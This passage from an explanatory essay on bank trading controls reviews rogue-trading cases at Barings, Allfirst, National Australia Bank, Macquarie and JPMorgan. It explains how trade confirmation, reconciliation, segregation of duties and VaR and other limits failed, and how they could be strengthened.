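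By late 1994 two of Leeson's superiors in London were complaining that they could not get detailed answers about Singapore's accounts. A senior executive wrote a report but did not reconcile the client loan accounts. Barings then gave that task to Jones and Leeson, which meant the trader would be checking his own records. It also asked another executive to supervise the back office in Singapore, but he declined. Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995), in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, report that Bax accepted that someone else should take over settlements only when Hawes travelled to Singapore around 6 February 1995, 17 days before Leeson fled.

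Managers found account 88888 within hours of Leeson's disappearance. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance ministry treated this as a sign that the managers had deliberately ignored it before. It is also good evidence for separating trading from record-keeping, because the records had been in the office all along and people could read them once Leeson no longer controlled access. The inspectors thought Barings could probably have averted collapse if it had acted before February, since the losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the final figure.

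### What outsiders could have seen

Deloitte & Touche audited the Singapore subsidiary for 1992 and 1993. In 2003 the High Court in London found the firm negligent but not liable for losses after April 1994, and reduced the damages because Barings was also at fault, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm took over the audit for 1994 and called the controls satisfactory. Clarke found that hard to reconcile with one man's control of both the front and back offices, which the auditors could have seen without detecting any false trades.

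Coopers found a gap of ¥7.778 billion, about £50 million, in January 1995. Leeson said the money was due from Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, an American firm, and produced a forged confirmation. The Singapore inspectors accused Bax and Peter Norris, the chief executive of Barings' investment bank, of playing down the gap and discouraging investigation. Both men denied it. The British inquiry could not determine whether Leeson had acted alone, partly because legal obstacles prevented it from obtaining documents in Singapore.

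SIMEX knew that account 88888 was very large, but its records listed the owner as a client. In his daily reports to the exchange, Leeson also offset the account's purchases against the arbitrage account's sales, which made the positions look smaller and reduced the margin due. On 11 January 1995 the exchange complained of a margin shortfall of about $116 million in the account. The Independent reports that the exchange's compliance chief found it unacceptable that nobody at Barings could explain the shortfall while Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft Barings' reply. On 8 February exchange officials brought up the size of the risk with Hawes and a colleague, who assured them that Barings could pay. The Singapore inspectors called the exchange negligent for taking such assurances at face value. The exchange could have seen from Osaka's published figures that Barings had bought there too.

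The inquiry found that Barings' reports to regulators contained nothing that could have alerted them to the unauthorised positions. But a bank normally had to give notice before committing more than 25% of its capital to one exposure, and in 1993 the Bank of England gave Barings an informal concession from this rule, then took almost two years to reimpose the limit. On capital of £350 million, 25% is just under £90 million, while the advances to Singapore had reached about £225 million by the end of 1994. The comparison is rough, because the rule did not apply to the group as a whole in this way. Still, a supervisor enforcing it would have had to ask why so much money was in Asia, even without knowing about account 88888. In a House of Lords debate in Hansard (1995), the opposition peer Lord Eatwell complained that the Bank had made no site visit to Barings in three years.

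### Separation on paper

Separating trading from record-keeping gives little protection if both report to the same manager, who can tell a clerk to drop a question and may have a bonus that depends on the answer. If Barings had put someone else in charge of the Singapore back office in 1992, but that person had reported to Leeson as general manager, the jobs would have been separate on paper and little else would have changed. At Allfirst, one executive was responsible for both trading and the staff who controlled it.

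Having many bosses can be just as bad. Barings used a matrix structure, in which Leeson answered to local managers for administration and to product managers elsewhere for trading. Bax and Jones, the local managers, said they had not felt responsible for his operations. Mary Walz in London and Fernando Gueler in Tokyo each thought the other supervised his daily trading. A clerk who wanted to report Leeson would have struggled to know whom to tell.

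Some of the junior staff knew enough to report Leeson. Gleeson and Eisenhammer quote the administrators' investigators, who found that floor traders knew much of the apparently profitable arbitrage was fictitious. Brokers who carried out the large transfers told the Singapore inspectors that they had only followed Leeson's instructions. It isn't clear how much each of them understood. But most of the help Leeson needed came from people doing what their manager asked, and he didn't need to bribe them or tell them the secret.

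A formally independent clerk may still depend on traders. Traders explain the products, answer the clerk's questions and complain when settlement is slow. Many clerks also hope to become traders, because trading pays far better, and a reputation for blocking trades would hurt their chances. Leeson, Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli all worked in support jobs before becoming traders, so they knew which checks their former colleagues took seriously. A bank could forbid such moves, but it would lose some good recruits. It could instead keep former clerks off desks whose trades they used to process.

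Real collusion defeats separation more completely. If a trader and a settlement clerk agree to hide a position, the bank's records can look as if two independent people had checked them. Much of the value of separation comes from the risk that the clerk may refuse and report the trader. That risk is lower when the request sounds like a small favour. At Société Générale, a trading assistant entered some of Kerviel's false trades for him. Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa needed less help because he both traded bonds and ran the department that held them.

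### The cost in a small office

When the auditors asked for an experienced person to run Singapore's back office, senior managers replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. They may have been right, but the size of the possible loss is a better guide than the workload to whether a post is worth paying for. A post costing £150,000 a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an £827 million loss by about 0.018 percentage points. In an office that could lose at most £5 million, it would have to lower the chance of that loss by 3 percentage points, which is much less plausible.

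Small offices have cheaper options. The exchange can send its statements straight to head office, where a clerk reconciles them with the trader's reports every day. The local office can keep a fixed sum for urgent margin calls, and head office can release more only when the request matches a statement. Distance makes this slower, and a clerk in another time zone may miss what a colleague in the room would notice. Barings already had much of the necessary data in London, so these checks would have taken somebody a few extra hours each day. An office that can't arrange them can still carry out clients' orders, but it should not take positions of its own.

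## Confirming trades and reconciling the records

Barings' London staff paid Leeson without first comparing his requests with their own figures. Confirmation and reconciliation make such comparisons routine. A trader may be able to enter anything in the bank's own records, but can't easily change those of a clearing house, a counterparty or the bank that holds the cash.

Much of the guidance below comes from the Ludwig report, formally titled *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, 2002). Eugene Ludwig, a former US bank regulator, led the inquiry into currency trading losses at Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore.

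### Four steps

Back-office staff should confirm every trade immediately, even if no money changes hands. The bank should send its own confirmation instead of waiting for the counterparty's, since a counterparty won't send one for a trade it never agreed to. Staff should take the counterparty's address or telephone number from a list that traders cannot edit. A document from the trader, or a call to a number the trader supplied, proves very little.

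Staff then match the bank's positions and cash against outside statements, looking for entries that appear in only one set of records. A trade that appears only in the bank's records may be fictitious, while one that appears only in the outside statements may be a real position that somebody is hiding. Brokers' statements should arrive daily. Ludwig's team also advised asking every counterparty once a year to confirm all its open trades as of the same date, so that a trader can't move a false position from one counterparty to another between checks.

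The third step is to sort the breaks. Most have innocent causes, such as a payment a day late or a mistyped price. Staff should record the age of each break, rank the breaks by size and seriousness, and send the older ones to someone outside the desk. They should measure size gross, so that two breaks of $80 million in opposite directions don't cancel out. A trade that the counterparty doesn't recognise should prompt a call the same day, even if it is small.

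Some breaks take time to resolve, and staff may put them in a suspense account. Suppose three currency forwards settle in cash today, and counterparties A, B and C owe the bank $5 million, $3 million and $4 million. Only $8 million arrives. The trader says C's payment is delayed, so a clerk moves the missing $4 million into the suspense account.

| | Bank's records before | Outside bank statement | Bank's records after |
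|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from A | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| Cash from B | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Cash from C | $4m | none | none |
| **Total cash** | **$12m** | **$8m** | **$8m** |
| Suspense: due from C | none | not applicable | $4m |
| **Total assets** | **$12m** | **not applicable** | **$12m** |

The cash figures now agree, so the reconciliation no longer shows a break. Total assets are still $12 million, which means the desk keeps its $4 million profit on the third forward. But if C never agreed to that forward, nobody owes the bank the money.

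The trader can keep this going by inventing a trade with D and telling the clerk that D has taken over C's debt. A new item that looks one day old then replaces the old one. Staff should therefore count the item's age from the original trade, and clear it only when the money arrives from outside the bank. If C denies the trade, the bank should write off the $4 million and start an investigation. Leeson's supposed claim on Spear, Leeds & Kellogg was such an item, and he supported it with a forgery that a call to the firm would probably have exposed.

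More recently, India's IndusInd Bank disclosed in its *Clarification on news item* (2025) that a whistleblower's complaint had led its internal auditors to 5.95 billion rupees (about $70 million) of unsubstantiated balances in "other assets". Staff had set these off against balances in "other liabilities" in January 2025. Cancelling one unsubstantiated balance against another removes both from the books without establishing what either was.

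### How Rusnak created false assets

John Rusnak joined Allfirst, a bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB) of Dublin, as a currency trader in July 1993. He told his managers that he profited from price differences between currency options and forwards, but he mostly made simple bets on which way a currency would move. In about 1997 he used forwards to buy a great deal of yen for future delivery. The yen fell, and he began inventing options to hide the loss.

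The scheme relied on options that were deep in the money, meaning the holder could use them at once for a large gain. A put option, or option to sell, is deep in the money when its set price is far above the market price. Buyers pay a large upfront sum, or premium, for such an option.

Rusnak typically entered two false trades together. In one, Allfirst sold a deep-in-the-money put on the yen, expiring that day, to the Tokyo or Singapore branch of a large bank. In the other, it bought an option from the same branch with the same strike price and premium, but expiring about a month later.

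Suppose each premium was $10 million. When Rusnak entered the pair, Allfirst's books showed a $10 million asset and a $10 million liability. By the evening the liability had expired, but the asset remained. The bank seemed to have gained $10 million, enough to offset a $10 million loss on real yen forwards. As the remaining option approached expiry, Rusnak replaced it with a new pair.

Anyone familiar with options should have found these trades absurd. An option with a month to run should cost more than the same option with a few hours left, and no sensible holder lets a deep-in-the-money option expire without exercising it. But Allfirst produced no report of expiring one-day options, and its system did not alert supervisors when a counterparty failed to exercise a profitable one.

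### Why a control that followed cash missed them

Allfirst's policy was to confirm all trades. At first Rusnak forged brokers' confirmations for the false options, but from September 1998 he mostly stopped. Ludwig's team concluded that he had apparently persuaded the clerk responsible that a pair of options with no net payment needed no confirmation. Confirming trades with Tokyo or Singapore also meant calling in the middle of the night. The clerk said that a meeting in early 2000 had approved the exception, but the investigators could not verify this, and the practice had begun well before then.

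Rusnak's argument probably sounded reasonable to someone whose job was to make sure that payments went to the right place, since a trade without a payment can't send money astray. The cash reconciliation didn't help either, because the bank's records showed a net payment of zero due and its account showed none made. The money was leaving through Rusnak's real forwards, which their counterparties would have confirmed, so staff checking cash would find genuine payments for genuine trades. The entries that hid the loss involved no cash, so someone had to ask the Tokyo branch whether it had sold the option to find them.

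From 1999 Rusnak did most of his real trading through prime brokerage accounts, first at Bank of America and later also at Citibank. Hedge funds often use such accounts, but banks rarely do. The broker settled Rusnak's currency trades with the other parties and rolled each day's trades into a forward between itself and Allfirst. The broker and Allfirst settled in cash once a month, and Allfirst posted no collateral in between. Rusnak's losses could therefore build up for weeks before the bank had to pay any cash, unlike losses on futures. He also entered false deals in the system that recorded these accounts, then reversed the deals before the monthly settlement.

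The back office complained in spring 1999 that it could not get confirmations for trades in the accounts. David Cronin, Allfirst's treasurer, briefly barred Rusnak from using the accounts. He then let trading resume on the understanding that Rusnak's managers would review every trade and the reason for it, and the back office adopted a policy of confirming each day's net settlement. The investigators found no evidence that the managers reviewed the trades, and the back office confirmed the settlements only some of the time. At the end of 1999 the hidden loss was $89.8 million, 13% of its eventual size.

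By early 2001 Rusnak's trading was using so much of Allfirst's balance sheet that finance staff and auditors were asking about it. His manager, Bob Ray, told him to cut back. Rusnak needed another source of cash, so from February 2001 he sold five genuine options, all deep in the money and lasting a year, for a total of $300 million. These were effectively loans, because Allfirst received a large sum at once and would probably have to pay it back when the options expired. Rusnak was open about this with the buyers, telling one that "we need to outsource our balance sheet funding".

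Allfirst correctly recorded the options as liabilities at first. Rusnak then entered false trades in which the bank bought them back, which removed the liabilities from its books. Unlike the original fraud, which recorded an asset that did not exist, this one hid a real debt. Asking Citibank and Bank of America for a list of their open trades with Allfirst would have revealed it.

| Date | False assets | Unrecorded liabilities | Total loss |
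|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | $89.8m | none | $89.8m |
| End of 2000 | $300.8m | none | $300.8m |
| End of 2001 | $293.2m | $380.8m | $674.0m |
| 8 February 2002 | $291.6m | $397.3m | $691.2m, including $2.3m of ordinary trading losses |

In 2001 the false assets stopped growing, but the loss more than doubled. An auditor who checked only whether the bank's assets existed would have missed more than half of the final loss.

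### Missed chances inside the bank

Allfirst's internal auditors did not test whether Rusnak's trades had proper confirmations in 1999. In August 2000 they checked 25 transactions, mostly exchange-traded products for which false trades were less of a risk. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, so checking one gave the auditors a roughly even chance of finding a false one. Checking two would have raised the chance to about 75%, and checking five to over 95%. Sampling the whole office at random would still have been a poor use of their time, and they would have done better to start with trades that no outsider had acknowledged.

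When the back office did ask questions, managers accepted weak answers. Around June 2000, staff asked Rusnak for a missing confirmation, and he produced one dated the day they asked, not the day he had first recorded the trade. Nobody in treasury management considered that he might have made the trade only after staff asked about it. On another occasion, Rusnak exceeded a $100 million credit limit with UBS by $86 million, which staff put down to "trader error". Risk control and credit staff each thought the other should investigate.

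The exchange rates used to value Rusnak's positions reached the back office through his own computer. A risk analyst called this "a failed procedure" in July 2000, and a colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed. In spring 2001 she found that the yen and euro figures in the spreadsheet did not come straight from Reuters, the data provider. Allfirst fixed the problem in October but never checked whether Rusnak had taken advantage of it. AIB's experts later found that he had. He also supplied false inputs to the bank's VaR calculation.

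The follow-up was weak partly because Cronin was responsible for both the profits from trading and the controls on it. The traders, the risk control staff and the back office all reported to him through their own managers. The back office had reported to Ray until Allfirst changed this after a regulator's recommendation, but Cronin still tended to side with Ray in disputes. Cronin's bonus depended on the profits of the whole bank, not on Rusnak's trading, so greed is not an obvious explanation. Ludwig's team put more weight on Cronin's trust in Ray and his inattention to currency trading.

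AIB had sent Cronin to Baltimore in 1989 and relied on him to monitor the treasury. Managers in Dublin and Baltimore each thought the other office was supervising him.

### Questions from outside

Several outsiders noticed the size of Rusnak's trading. In March 2000 Citibank asked AIB's group treasurer whether Allfirst could cover a settlement of more than $1 billion. The treasurer said yes and had a member of his staff look into it, who asked Allfirst's risk staff to make a "discreet" inquiry. The risk staff replied, correctly, that Citibank owed Allfirst even more, so the net payment would go to Allfirst. This satisfied everyone, and nobody asked why a desk that expected to earn $1 million to $2 million a year had such large gross positions.

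In May 2001 someone in the market told AIB that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. Michael Buckley, AIB's chief executive, called Cronin, who replied in writing that turnover had averaged $159 million a day over the previous two weeks. Over the following period it was at least three or four times that. In June Cronin began to receive daily reports, some of which showed turnover of nearly $4 billion, but he did not move to close Rusnak's positions until January 2002.

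In autumn 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, asked about cash flows from currency trading. Allfirst's finance staff found large offsetting positions and asked internal audit to examine trading closely in its next review. In January 2002 AIB queried open currency positions of over $100 million in a report meant for Ireland's central bank. Cronin passed the question to a finance officer, who seems to have discussed it with Rusnak. Rusnak blamed a reporting error.

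These outsiders had seen only that the trading was large, which does not prove fraud. AIB could have followed up on their questions by asking Citibank and Bank of America for complete statements and comparing them with Allfirst's books. Instead, it accepted the explanations people at Allfirst gave for the positions.

### Twelve telephone calls

In early December 2001 the clerk's supervisor saw two option tickets on the clerk's desk without confirmations. The clerk explained that the trades offset each other and were with Asian counterparties. The supervisor pointed out that the options had different expiry dates. By his account, he told the clerk to confirm these and all similar trades, but the clerk remembered only a suggestion to look into it. Neither raised the matter again for almost two months.

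On 30 January 2002 the supervisor found two more tickets without confirmations. This time he had the clerk go through the files, and they found 12 unconfirmed trades. The clerk called the counterparties that night. Those he reached said they either had no record of the options or did not trade such options at all.

Two days later Rusnak left 12 written confirmations on the clerk's desk. He had made them on his computer with copied logos and kept them in a file called "fake docs". Back-office staff thought they looked wrong and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Rusnak threatened to resign. Ray agreed that the papers looked odd, but warned that back-office staff would lose their jobs if the bank lost Rusnak's profits. By then it was Friday in Baltimore and the Asian markets had closed for the weekend. Rusnak promised to provide a broker's number on Sunday evening, never called,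 and did not come to work on Monday 4 February.

AIB and Allfirst then examined trades with 71 counterparties. All the trades with 19 Asian counterparties were false, and five other counterparties held real options that Rusnak had removed from the books. The banks found no problems with the remaining 47. AIB (2002) announced that it would dismiss six people besides Rusnak, including Cronin, Ray and the head of internal audit, and end Allfirst's trading on its own account.

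The delay since December added relatively little to the loss, which had already reached $674 million by the end of that month. Making the same calls in late 1998, when Rusnak mostly stopped forging confirmations, would probably have saved Allfirst more than $600 million.

### Gaps that remain after automation

Electronic confirmation removes several of the weaknesses that Rusnak exploited. Both parties submit their terms, software compares them, and a trade with no match remains on a list until someone deals with it. Clerks no longer have to telephone Tokyo at night to confirm trades. Central clearing also adds the clearing house's own record and daily payments for losses. But both safeguards depend on which trades the bank includes in the comparison.

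Macquarie Bank's London branch left some trades out of its checks. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined the branch £13 million after a fairly junior metals trader recorded 426 fictitious trades over 20 months. They appeared in the bank's system as exchange-traded futures, but no exchange had a record of them. Every evening staff compared the futures in that system with data from the exchanges, which should have exposed the false trades within a day.

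The comparison excluded any trade with a clearing date in the future, and no other check covered those trades. The trader gave his false trades future clearing dates and kept postponing them. A second control, which looked for unusual changes to trades, automatically treated these futures contracts as explained because staff assumed that the reconciliation covered them. Macquarie had known about the design fault before the first false trade. In July 2020 staff noticed that some of the trader's trades had gone several days without a match, but they did not follow the matter through. At least one employee knew about the future dates by November 2021, three months before the bank discovered the fraud. Closing the trader's positions cost about $57.8 million.

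A bank can guard against this by counting all the trades in its system each night and accounting for every one that the reconciliation leaves out. If 1,000 trades are in the system and staff compare 960 with outside records, someone should be able to explain why the other 40 weren't compared.

Late booking creates the opposite problem: a real trade exists outside the bank before it appears in the bank's records. A clearing house's statement will show the trade the same day. For a forward between two banks, the first sign may be a confirmation from the counterparty that matches nothing in the system. If staff set such confirmations aside until the trader enters the trade, the trader has time to see whether it makes money.

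Trades between two desks of the same bank are harder to check, because no outsider can confirm them. The false internal trades at UBS relied on this, and IndusInd had a problem with genuine ones. Its desks passed currency risk to one another, and the bank then hedged that risk with outside parties. According to *How Indian bank IndusInd's push for profits and lax controls drove it to a crisis*, the bank revalued the external trades at market prices but not the matching internal ones. It reported gains on the external trades but left losses on the internal ones out of its results.

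IndusInd Bank's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to incorrect accounting for internal trades, especially those that ended early. The bank had stopped making such trades in April 2024. It wrote off 19.6 billion rupees, about $230 million, of paper profits that had built up since the 2015–16 financial year. The auditors reported in IndusInd Bank's annual results (2025) that investigations had found senior officials involved in overriding key controls and concealing the practice from the board.

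Internal trades have no outside counterparty to confirm them, but finance staff can check them by adding up the results. One desk's gain on an internal trade is the other desk's loss, so if both sides are valued at the same price, the profits and losses on all the bank's internal trades should add up to zero. Any other total means that a side is missing or has the wrong value.

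## Setting limits that bind

Confirmation and reconciliation establish which trades are real, and limits restrict how much a trader may risk. Staff usually measure a trader's use of a limit from the bank's own records, so a fictitious trade that gets past the back office can also make a dangerous position look small. But false records explain only some of the failures. At National Australia Bank, reports showed limit breaches day after day, and managers approved them.

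### Choosing what to limit

The board normally decides how much the bank may risk in trading. Risk staff divide that amount among the desks, and the head of each desk may divide that desk's share among its traders. Nobody whose bonus depends on a desk's profit should be able to raise its limits.

| Limit on | What it restricts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Net position | Purchases minus sales | A hedge that is fictitious or a poor match |
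| Gross position | Purchases plus sales | Whether the trades offset each other, and any trade missing from the records |
| Losses (stop-loss) | The loss over a day or month | Losses hidden by false prices, and sudden jumps in the market |
| Counterparty exposure | What one outside party could fail to pay | Losses from market prices |
| Value at risk (VaR) | The estimated loss on a bad day | Losses beyond that estimate, and false entries |

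A net limit suits a desk whose trades actually offset each other. The €125 million limit on Jérôme Kerviel's desk at Société Générale applied to its net position, so fictitious hedges could keep him within it.

Under a stop-loss, a trader who has lost a set amount must close the position or get permission to keep it. This caps the loss only if the trader can sell in time. If an index falls 4% overnight, a trader with a €100 million long position in it and a €1 million stop-loss has lost €4 million before the market opens.

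Counterparty limits serve a different purpose, but they can expose a false trade because every trade needs a named counterparty and uses some of that party's limit. At Allfirst, many of John Rusnak's breaches of these limits arose on trades awaiting settlement. According to the Ludwig report, the breaches attracted less attention because the trades had settled by the time anyone noticed. Staff should therefore investigate a breach even after it has disappeared.

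The time of measurement matters too. An overnight limit applies to positions at the close of business, and an intraday limit applies throughout the day. A trader who faces only an overnight limit can build up a huge position in the morning and sell it by evening, and knows exactly when a false entry has to be in place. In late 2001 David Cronin, Allfirst's treasurer, ordered Rusnak to bring his use of the balance sheet below $150 million by the end of the year. Rusnak met the deadline, but in mid-January the figure jumped to well over $200 million in one day. Occasional unannounced checks would make such temporary reductions harder to arrange.

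### Working out VaR

VaR lets a bank compare the risk of shares, currencies and bonds on a single scale. For a simple position the formula is:

VaR = V × σ × z

Here V is the position's net market value, and σ (sigma) is its daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily percentage changes. The number z depends on how rare a loss the bank wants to measure. If daily changes average zero and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, z is about 2.33 for a 99% VaR.

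Suppose a trader buys €100 million of index futures and the index has a daily volatility of 1.5%. The 99% VaR is €100 million × 0.015 × 2.33, or about €3.5 million. The position should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, which is two or three days a year. The trader then enters a fictitious sale of €95 million.

| | Actual position | Position in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|
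| Net position | €100m | €5m |
| Gross position | €100m | €195m |
| 99% VaR | €3.5m | €0.17m |
| Loss if the index falls 3% | €3m | €0.15m |

If the trader's VaR limit is €1 million, the real position uses three and a half times the limit, while the recorded one uses about a sixth of it.

Real hedges seldom cancel risk so completely. If the €95 million sale were real but in a different index, with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the VaR would be about €1.5 million. A desk with large offsetting positions should therefore show noticeable gains and losses. Ludwig's team applied this test to Rusnak and found that even if his supposed hedges had existed, small mismatches on positions of that size would have produced gains and losses many times larger than his stop-loss limit. His manager, Bob Ray, could have worked this out without suspecting any particular trade.

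VaR has other weaknesses even when every entry is true. As in the doubling example, it ignores how large the rarest losses are. A 10% fall in the index would cost €10 million, almost three times the VaR. A VaR limit also allows larger positions when markets are calm. At a volatility of 1.5%, a €1 million limit allows a position of about €29 million. If volatility halves, it allows €57 million, and the trader may still hold that larger position when volatility rises again.

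Banks therefore add stress tests, which estimate the loss from a chosen disaster, such as a 20% fall in share prices. Ludwig's team recommended them for Allfirst's parent, AIB. Stress tests account for rare events but do not correct for false records. In the example, a stress test of the recorded position would show a loss of €1 million, although the real position would lose €20 million.

### How Rusnak stayed within his limits

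Allfirst set a VaR limit of $2.5 million for all its currency trading and allocated $1.55 million of that to Rusnak. Its model generated 1,000 hypothetical sets of exchange rates and volatilities, calculated his profit or loss in each, and took the tenth-worst result as the 99% VaR. The inputs were false, though the method was reasonable.

The fictitious options described earlier seemed to hedge Rusnak's real trades, which lowered the VaR. His recorded positions were often still too large, so he also invented "holdovers", trades supposedly made late in the day that had not yet reached the bank's system. He never entered them there. An employee in risk control was supposed to check his VaR independently, but her spreadsheet took the holdovers from Rusnak's own computer.

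When AIB's finance staff later examined three months of records, they found holdovers on 52 of the 58 days they sampled. Rusnak sometimes left the same one in place for three days running. Checking each day's holdovers against the next day's trades would have exposed the trick. Risk control and internal audit both knew that he often reported holdovers, but neither made this check.

According to the bank's systems, Rusnak rarely exceeded his $1.55 million limit. A trader at that limit should lose more than $1.55 million on only one day in 100. Yet Rusnak's hidden loss grew by $373 million in 2001, an average of about $1.5 million per trading day.

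Ray had also given Rusnak a monthly stop-loss of $200,000. Rusnak evaded it with the false prices described earlier, mostly by inventing forward points, the difference between today's exchange rate and the rate for a later date. Staff did not compare the stop-loss figures with the general ledger, the bank's main accounting record. The ledger showed large daily swings in his results, which consistently shrank by the end of the month.

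VaR limits were the only measure specific to currency trading risk in the briefing books for the committee that oversaw Allfirst's market risks, so its members had no other figure to check them against.

### Approved breaches at National Australia Bank

Rusnak worked hard to appear within his limits, but four currency options traders at National Australia Bank (NAB) did not need to. The bank's own reports had shown limit breaches for more than two years when it disclosed a loss of A$360 million in January 2004.

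PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) investigated for the bank, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, held its own inquiry. *Corporate Governance And Fraud* (Weston, 2007) uses both reports to explain how the traders hid losses. They used a gap of about an hour around the system's end-of-day processing to enter false details and then correct them. In 2003 they also invented internal currency trades that recorded a profit on their desk without a matching loss elsewhere in the bank. PwC counted 467 of these trades that year. In October the back office stopped checking internal options, so the traders also entered 78 false options, which could stay in the records for longer.

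None of this kept the desk within its limits. In December 2001 internal auditors reported that the desk had breached them on 61 out of 61 days. The global head of foreign exchange had approved the breaches, but there was no record of why they had happened or how the desk would correct them. The auditors gave the breaches their most serious rating, which should have sent the issue to the board's audit committee, but the committee never received it.

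One reason people ignored the breaches was that they didn't trust the numbers. NAB's VaR calculation left out the volatility smile, the tendency of options with strike prices far from the market price to cost more than a simple model predicts. Risk.net's *Learning lessons from NAB* reports that staff had regarded the desk's VaR as unreliable for three years. The doubt was justified, but it was a poor reason to let the desk keep trading. In late 2003 the traders were selling the kind of option that such a model probably undervalues, so the bank could easily have owed more than it thought. A bank that can't calculate a desk's VaR can set a cruder limit in the meantime, such as a maximum gross amount of options.

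NAB upgraded the system in October 2003. The new figures were consistently above the desk's limits, and managers dismissed them as unreliable too.

*Whale Watching on the Trading Floor* (Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch, 2019) reports that the desk's VaR had reached A$40 million by the end of December, more than 12 times its daily limit of A$3.25 million. The paper counts 866 limit breaches but dates them inconsistently, to October in one place and to the whole last quarter of 2003 in another. Even over the full quarter, they average about 13 per trading day. Yet in mid-December the board's minutes recorded that traders worked "within tight limit structures".

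NAB's risk department knew about the breaches and reported them to the head of foreign exchange, who supervised the traders, but to no one more senior. In a January 2003 letter, APRA had warned the bank about lax limit management and a culture of ignoring risk policies. Rafeld and colleagues report that the chairman did not share the full letter with the board. According to Risk.net's *NAB releases Apra report*, the regulator later found that NAB had no formal policy for dealing with breaches, and that it was unclear who had the authority to make a desk reduce its risk.

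Stopping the traders would have been worthwhile even in October. They had bet that the US dollar would recover, but it fell about 10% against the Australian dollar in the last quarter of 2003, and they kept adding to their positions. If NAB had forced the desk back within its limit when the upgraded system produced its first figures, it would probably have avoided much of the loss, even without finding any of the false trades.

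Catherine Walter (2004), a NAB director, wrote to the board that it could not present PwC's report as independent. East & Partners' *PwC boss lays down the law to Walters* reports that PwC rejected this, saying APRA's separate inquiry supported its findings. The dispute matters more for assigning blame than for the limits, because both investigations found that the bank had tolerated the breaches.

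APRA ordered NAB to raise its capital ratio to 10%, withdrew permission for it to use its own models to calculate capital for market risk, and told the board to approve new limits by 30 April. It also barred the bank from trading currency options for itself or for corporate customers until it had fixed the problems. Risk.net's *NAB publishes report on options losses* quotes the new chief executive, John Stewart, promising "a zero-tolerance policy towards unauthorised limit breaches". Managers had authorised the earlier breaches, so this policy would not by itself have prevented them.

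### Raising the limit at JPMorgan

JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The bank's Chief Investment Office had set up the portfolio to protect the bank if borrowers got into trouble. The press nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale". In January 2012 managers gave the traders a new strategy with conflicting aims. According to Rafeld and colleagues, the portfolio then grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

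According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a portfolio in the bank's Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank above its VaR limit of $125 million in January 2012. Senior executives approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million overnight. This gave the traders room to take more risk, even though they had not halved the risk they already held.

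Part of the improvement came from a mistake. JPMorgan's task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet in the new model divided changes in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average, as the designer had intended. If a rate rises from 100 to 102, dividing by the average gives a change of about 2%, and dividing by the sum gives about 1%. The error made the market look roughly half as volatile as it was. The bank went back to the old model in May 2012.

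Banks sometimes need a higher limit or a better model, and neither change proves bad faith. But the desk that benefits has an interest in the result, so people outside it should test the new model, and the bank should run the old and new models side by side for a while. The bank should also adjust the limit, because if a new model halves the VaR of an unchanged position, keeping the old limit lets the desk double its position.

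There were warnings besides VaR. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The size of the trades was also a danger, because a one-day VaR assumes the bank can sell at close to the market price. Rafeld and colleagues calculate that in February and March the office accounted for 48% of trading in one group of contracts on European companies' debt. A seller that large has few potential buyers, and hedge funds that had noticed the office's position were betting against it.

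Rafeld and colleagues call this "collusive rogue trading", a category that includes unauthorised dealing by traders together with their supervisors. The case does not fit the usual meaning of rogue trading very well, because the positions were real and appeared in the bank's records, and managers knew about the portfolio, discussed its strategy and allowed it to exceed its limits. A better argument for the label is regulators' finding that traders had hidden some of the losses by entering flattering prices. US prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues but dropped the case in 2017, saying that they could no longer rely on his evidence. Even if the two did falsify prices, they had not needed a fictitious hedge to build the position.

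### Making a limit credible

Independent inputs would have prevented most of Rusnak's manipulation. Risk staff should take trades from the official records and prices directly from the market, not from a file the trader supplies. They can also calculate VaR twice, once with every recorded trade and once without those that no outsider has confirmed. In the index example, the first calculation gives €0.17 million and the second €3.5 million. Some difference is normal early in the day, but a large one that lasts for days needs an explanation. For futures, the clearing house's margin demand is another check. At 5%, it would be €5 million for the real position but only €250,000 for the recorded net position.

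Ludwig's team recommended limits on gross as well as net positions. A gross limit of €120 million would have stopped the fictitious sale in the example, because the desk's recorded gross position reached €195 million. But some honest desks make thousands of offsetting trades for customers and would constantly breach a tight gross limit. A bank can set the limit according to what each desk normally needs and ask for an explanation when the gross position grows much faster than customer business or expected profit.

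The bank should also decide in advance what happens when a trader breaches a limit. The simplest response is to make the trader sell at once, but this can be unfair and expensive. A €25 million position in the same index has a VaR of about €0.9 million, within the €1 million limit. If volatility doubles, the VaR rises to about €1.7 million even though the trader has done nothing, and selling into a panic may cost more than waiting.

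The bank can fix the procedure for handling a breach. The risk department reports it the same day to someone outside the desk, and the trader may not make any trade that adds to the risk. By a set deadline, the trader either gets back within the limit or obtains a temporary increase from whoever set it. The approval should state the reason, the new amount and the end date, and each repeat should go to a more senior person. Exceptions for profitable traders are the hardest to refuse, and managers at UBS later let breaches pass. A manager who approves an excess 61 days in a row has in effect raised the limit without asking the board. If a desk does need a higher limit, the board can raise it openly and accept responsibility for the extra risk.

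## Checking that reported profits are real

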